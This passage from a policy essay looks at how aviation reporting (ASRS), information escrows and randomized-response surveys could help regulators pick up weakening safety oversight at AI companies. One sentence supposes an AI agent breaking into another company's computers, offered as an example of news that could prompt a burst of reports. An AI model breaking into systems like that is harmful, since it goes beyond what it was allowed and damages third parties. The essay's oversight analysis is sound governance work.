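Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may telephone the reporter to clarify something. They combine all reports of one event into a single record, so five accounts of one near miss count as one event. A repeated rumour should be treated the same way. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name, remove other identifying details and destroy the original. The programme's director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never broken a reporter's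 confidentiality in a million reports.

The system took in about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or one for every 278 reports. It can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to those who can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern.

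The director also credits the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight. This is the programme's own account of its success, and we can't tell from a list of repairs how many accidents the programme prevented.

SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based only on the number of reports. That number depends on how much people fly and on what they gain by reporting. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer. Many airlines also encourage pilots to write to them when flight data show something unusual, which may change what pilots send to NASA. The immunity offered to reporters probably attracts people who fear a penalty more than people who have noticed that something is getting worse.

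Most alerts concern a specific, identifiable hazard. Between 2014 and 2023, a quarter were about the condition of airport facilities. Detecting a slow danger requires something closer to the studies that follow one kind of small incident for years. NASA's analysts, for example, have tracked encounters with the turbulence behind other aircraft since 2007 and send the FAA a report every three months.

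Medicine has a comparable scheme for drugs. Manufacturers must report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration, and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. One patient's heart attack is weak evidence against a drug, because some patients would have had one anyway. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) note in *Information Escrows* that the agency held about 10,000 reports on the diabetes medicine Avandia when doctors began to publicise their concerns, and that doctors and patients often don't report, partly because they may be blamed for a wrong prescription or a missed dose.

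An AI version of ASRS would need a different kind of immunity, because a pilot fears the regulator, which can take away her licence, while an AI researcher mainly fears her employer. A government agency's promise not to fine the researcher would help little without protection from dismissal. The ten-day limit would also exclude most slow problems, since nobody can say on which day a year of shrinking tests became reportable. The office would also receive far fewer reports. If staff at all the frontier companies together sent 20 a month and one in 278 led to an alert, as in aviation, it would issue less than one alert a year.

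### Keeping reports locked until others match them

Ayres and Unkovic tackled a different problem, which is that nobody wants to complain first. A lone accuser is easy to discredit. She may also doubt her own judgement until she hears that others saw the same thing. They proposed an information escrow, a kind of locked box for accusations, and developed it mainly for sexual harassment at universities:

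1. A person deposits her complaint with a trusted agent and names the accused.
2. The agent keeps it secret. She doesn't learn whether anyone else has complained about the same person.
3. When the agent holds an agreed number of matching complaints, such as two, it sends them all to the authorities at once.
4. If no match arrives, her complaint stays in the box, though she can still complain openly.

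Nobody has to go first, and later complaints are more credible because the people making them could not have copied the earlier ones. This gives the reports some of the independence that the pooling calculation needs, but they can still reflect a rumour that the depositors had already shared.

Ayres and Unkovic estimated the effect of an escrow by simulating professors who harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain without an escrow, that another 20% would complain once somebody else had, and that 15% of those who would have stayed silent would use the escrow. With the escrow, the chance that a harasser faced an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. It rose from 34.4% to 40.7% for a professor with four victims, but fell from 10% to 9.5% for one with a single victim, because a few students who would have complained openly used the escrow instead.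 About 74% of deposits never had a match. The assumptions came from informally asking professors and students, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size.

At an AI company, the agent would struggle to decide which reports match. Two complaints about the same professor can be matched by name, but reports about AI development may have no such obvious link. One employee may report that the testing team has shrunk, another that reviews are shorter, and a third that testers now receive older versions of a model. The agent would need to understand AI development to tell whether these were three signs of one decline or three unrelated decisions. Ayres and Unkovic saw this difficulty with complaints about whole departments, where they expected thresholds to be hard to set.

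A locked box is less likely to open when the team is small. Under the simulation's assumptions, each witness has about a 14% chance of depositing a report. If the agent waits for three reports before opening the box, the chance that it opens is 81% for a team of 30 witnesses but only 9% for a team of eight. Lowering the threshold to two raises the smaller team's chance to 31%. The box also delays warning because it holds back the earliest reports. The agent could reduce this delay by telling the regulator how many reports it holds about each company, without releasing their contents. The regulator could then apply the cumulative-sum rule to those counts.

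### Hiding who complained

An employee who reports anonymously may still be exposed by the response to the report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies this with a model of three people: a manager who may misbehave, an employee who can see whether he does, and an outsider, such as a regulator, who can intervene but can't verify what the employee tells her. The manager threatens to punish the employee if the outsider intervenes.

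If the regulator inspects after every complaint and never otherwise, an inspection proves that the employee complained. The manager can then keep the employee quiet by threatening to retaliate if an inspection comes, and since none comes, he never has to carry out the threat. A regulator who responds too eagerly to complaints therefore stops receiving them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that she must sometimes inspect without a complaint and sometimes leave a complaint alone, so that an inspection is weaker evidence of a complaint.

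Suppose the regulator inspects 70% of the time after a complaint and 30% of the time without one. If the manager thought there was a 10% chance that the employee would complain, an inspection would raise that estimate to only about 21%. If he carries out his threat after every inspection, the employee risks punishment 30% of the time even when she keeps quiet, and speaking up adds 40 percentage points to that risk instead of 100. He would also expect about eight in ten of his punishments to fall on an employee who had kept quiet, and he loses something each time he punishes. The drawback is that the regulator wastes some inspections and ignores 30% of complaints.

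Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried a related idea in a telephone survey of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer (2,245 workers, according to VoxDev). For some of them, the system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. Anyone whose answer leaked could then plausibly say that the system had generated the complaint. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% of workers to nearly 6%, of sexual harassment from 1.8% to nearly 7%, and of threatening behaviour from 9.9% to about 14%. Nobody could verify the individual answers, but increases this large suggest that direct questions had missed most of the harassment.

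The researchers can subtract the false complaints because they know how many the machine adds. For example, if the machine turns a random 20% of answers into complaints and 25% of the recorded answers are complaints, the true share is about 6% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0625 = 0.25).

An AI company, or an auditor with access to its staff, could use this method to ask everyone whether human review has weakened since last year, which would also solve the problem of the silent 80. Anthropic's staff surveys on replacing junior researchers went to 16 and 18 named people, and a garbled survey that small would be nearly useless. In a team of eight, the machine would add zero to three false complaints in most rounds, so one or two real ones would not stand out.

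The combined results still have to identify small teams. Boudreau and colleagues found that leaving out team names did not significantly increase reporting and made it impossible to see which teams had a problem. Victims were also often the only victim in their team, so an escrow that waited for a second complaint from the same team would have missed them.

### Where the combined signal could mislead

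Independence between reports is probably the hardest condition to meet in AI. Beri and Baker, in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, describe the industry as relatively tight-knit. Researchers change employers, share friends and read the same arguments, so worry can spread between companies without anyone having seen anything new. Over 1,200 AI workers signed the same letter in July 2026, and a regulator would be wrong to treat their signatures as 1,200 independent observations.

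Asking employees for observations instead of opinions would help make their reports worth combining. Each engineer can contribute a separate fact when asked "How many of the model's code changes did you read last week?", but if asked "Are you worried about oversight?", they may all repeat an opinion they heard from the same source. Answers to the factual question are also easier to compare a year later.

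News coverage can also trigger a warning by prompting more people to report, as the rush of reports about Boeing after the door plug blew out suggests. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, staff everywhere may start to report old worries. An office collecting the reports could account for this by asking each reporter when they first noticed the problem and sorting the reports by that date.

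The consequences of an alarm affect the reports themselves. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser who faces punishment on the strength of several accusations. If the punishment is severe, he has a strong reason not to give two people something to report. A witness can therefore guess that her colleague saw nothing and that she would be accusing him alone. Whether people report then depends on what they expect others to do, and their accusations can become almost worthless as evidence. In the model, a milder punishment is one remedy. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds that accusations also lose their value as evidence when the penalty is severe and a court adds them up to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offence.

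The parallel with AI companies is loose, since a company that cuts back its tests is not choosing victims. But if forty reports automatically blocked a product launch, employees who disliked the product would have a reason to organise, and managers would have a reason to spread the cuts so that few people saw more than one. If forty reports only obliged the company to hand over its test records, both sides would have less reason to game the system, and a false alarm would do little harm.

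People also have to read the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, for which Beri and Baker cite a staff of 30 to 50. That is 500 to 830 tips each, or 220 to 370 without the 14,000 that came from two people. Beri and Baker recommend a well-funded AI office with a body that advises people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation. The readers would need technical skill as well as time, for instance to judge OpenAI's claim that automation had made its shorter tests more efficient. ASRS can hire retired pilots and mechanics, but people with equivalent knowledge of frontier AI mostly work for the companies they would be assessing, or hold equity in them.

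### Proposals for AI since 2025

Several proposals would build parts of such a system. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a possible government-led effort to build AI that matches people at most tasks. Its technical staff would have a dissent channel, and a surrogate could argue a dissenter's case to keep her name secret. The channel would have to resolve each concern, which would make it harder for managers to acknowledge a concern and then ignore it. But it would handle concerns one at a time, so someone else would still have to notice when many of them pointed to the same problem.

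*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that employees could disclose small, agreed amounts of information to an outside verifier who checks whether a country or company is keeping to a treaty. They could describe a possible violation in general terms and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code. This limit suits small reports, because a single observation about staffing or review reveals little. By combining hundreds of reports, the verifier might learn that a company's safety practice is failing, but might also learn things the company considers secret.

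Aviation's separation of roles also has supporters in AI policy. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reports under the EU's AI Act from legal liability and to create independent investigators. It warns that companies may otherwise suppress reports, or regulators may use them for political ends. The EU's AI Office both runs its reporting tool and enforces the rules. This arrangement is closer to the FAA's 1975 programme, which drew few reports, than to NASA's, although people using the EU tool more often report their employers' breaches than their own.

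*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for grading official incident-reporting systems, including whether they explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks, and whether authorities have published records since 2024 of how they handled specific incidents. If a test has become 60% shorter over two years, an employee could report this as a hazardous situation, as long as the form doesn't require a date. It wouldn't be a near miss, because no accident almost happened on any particular day.
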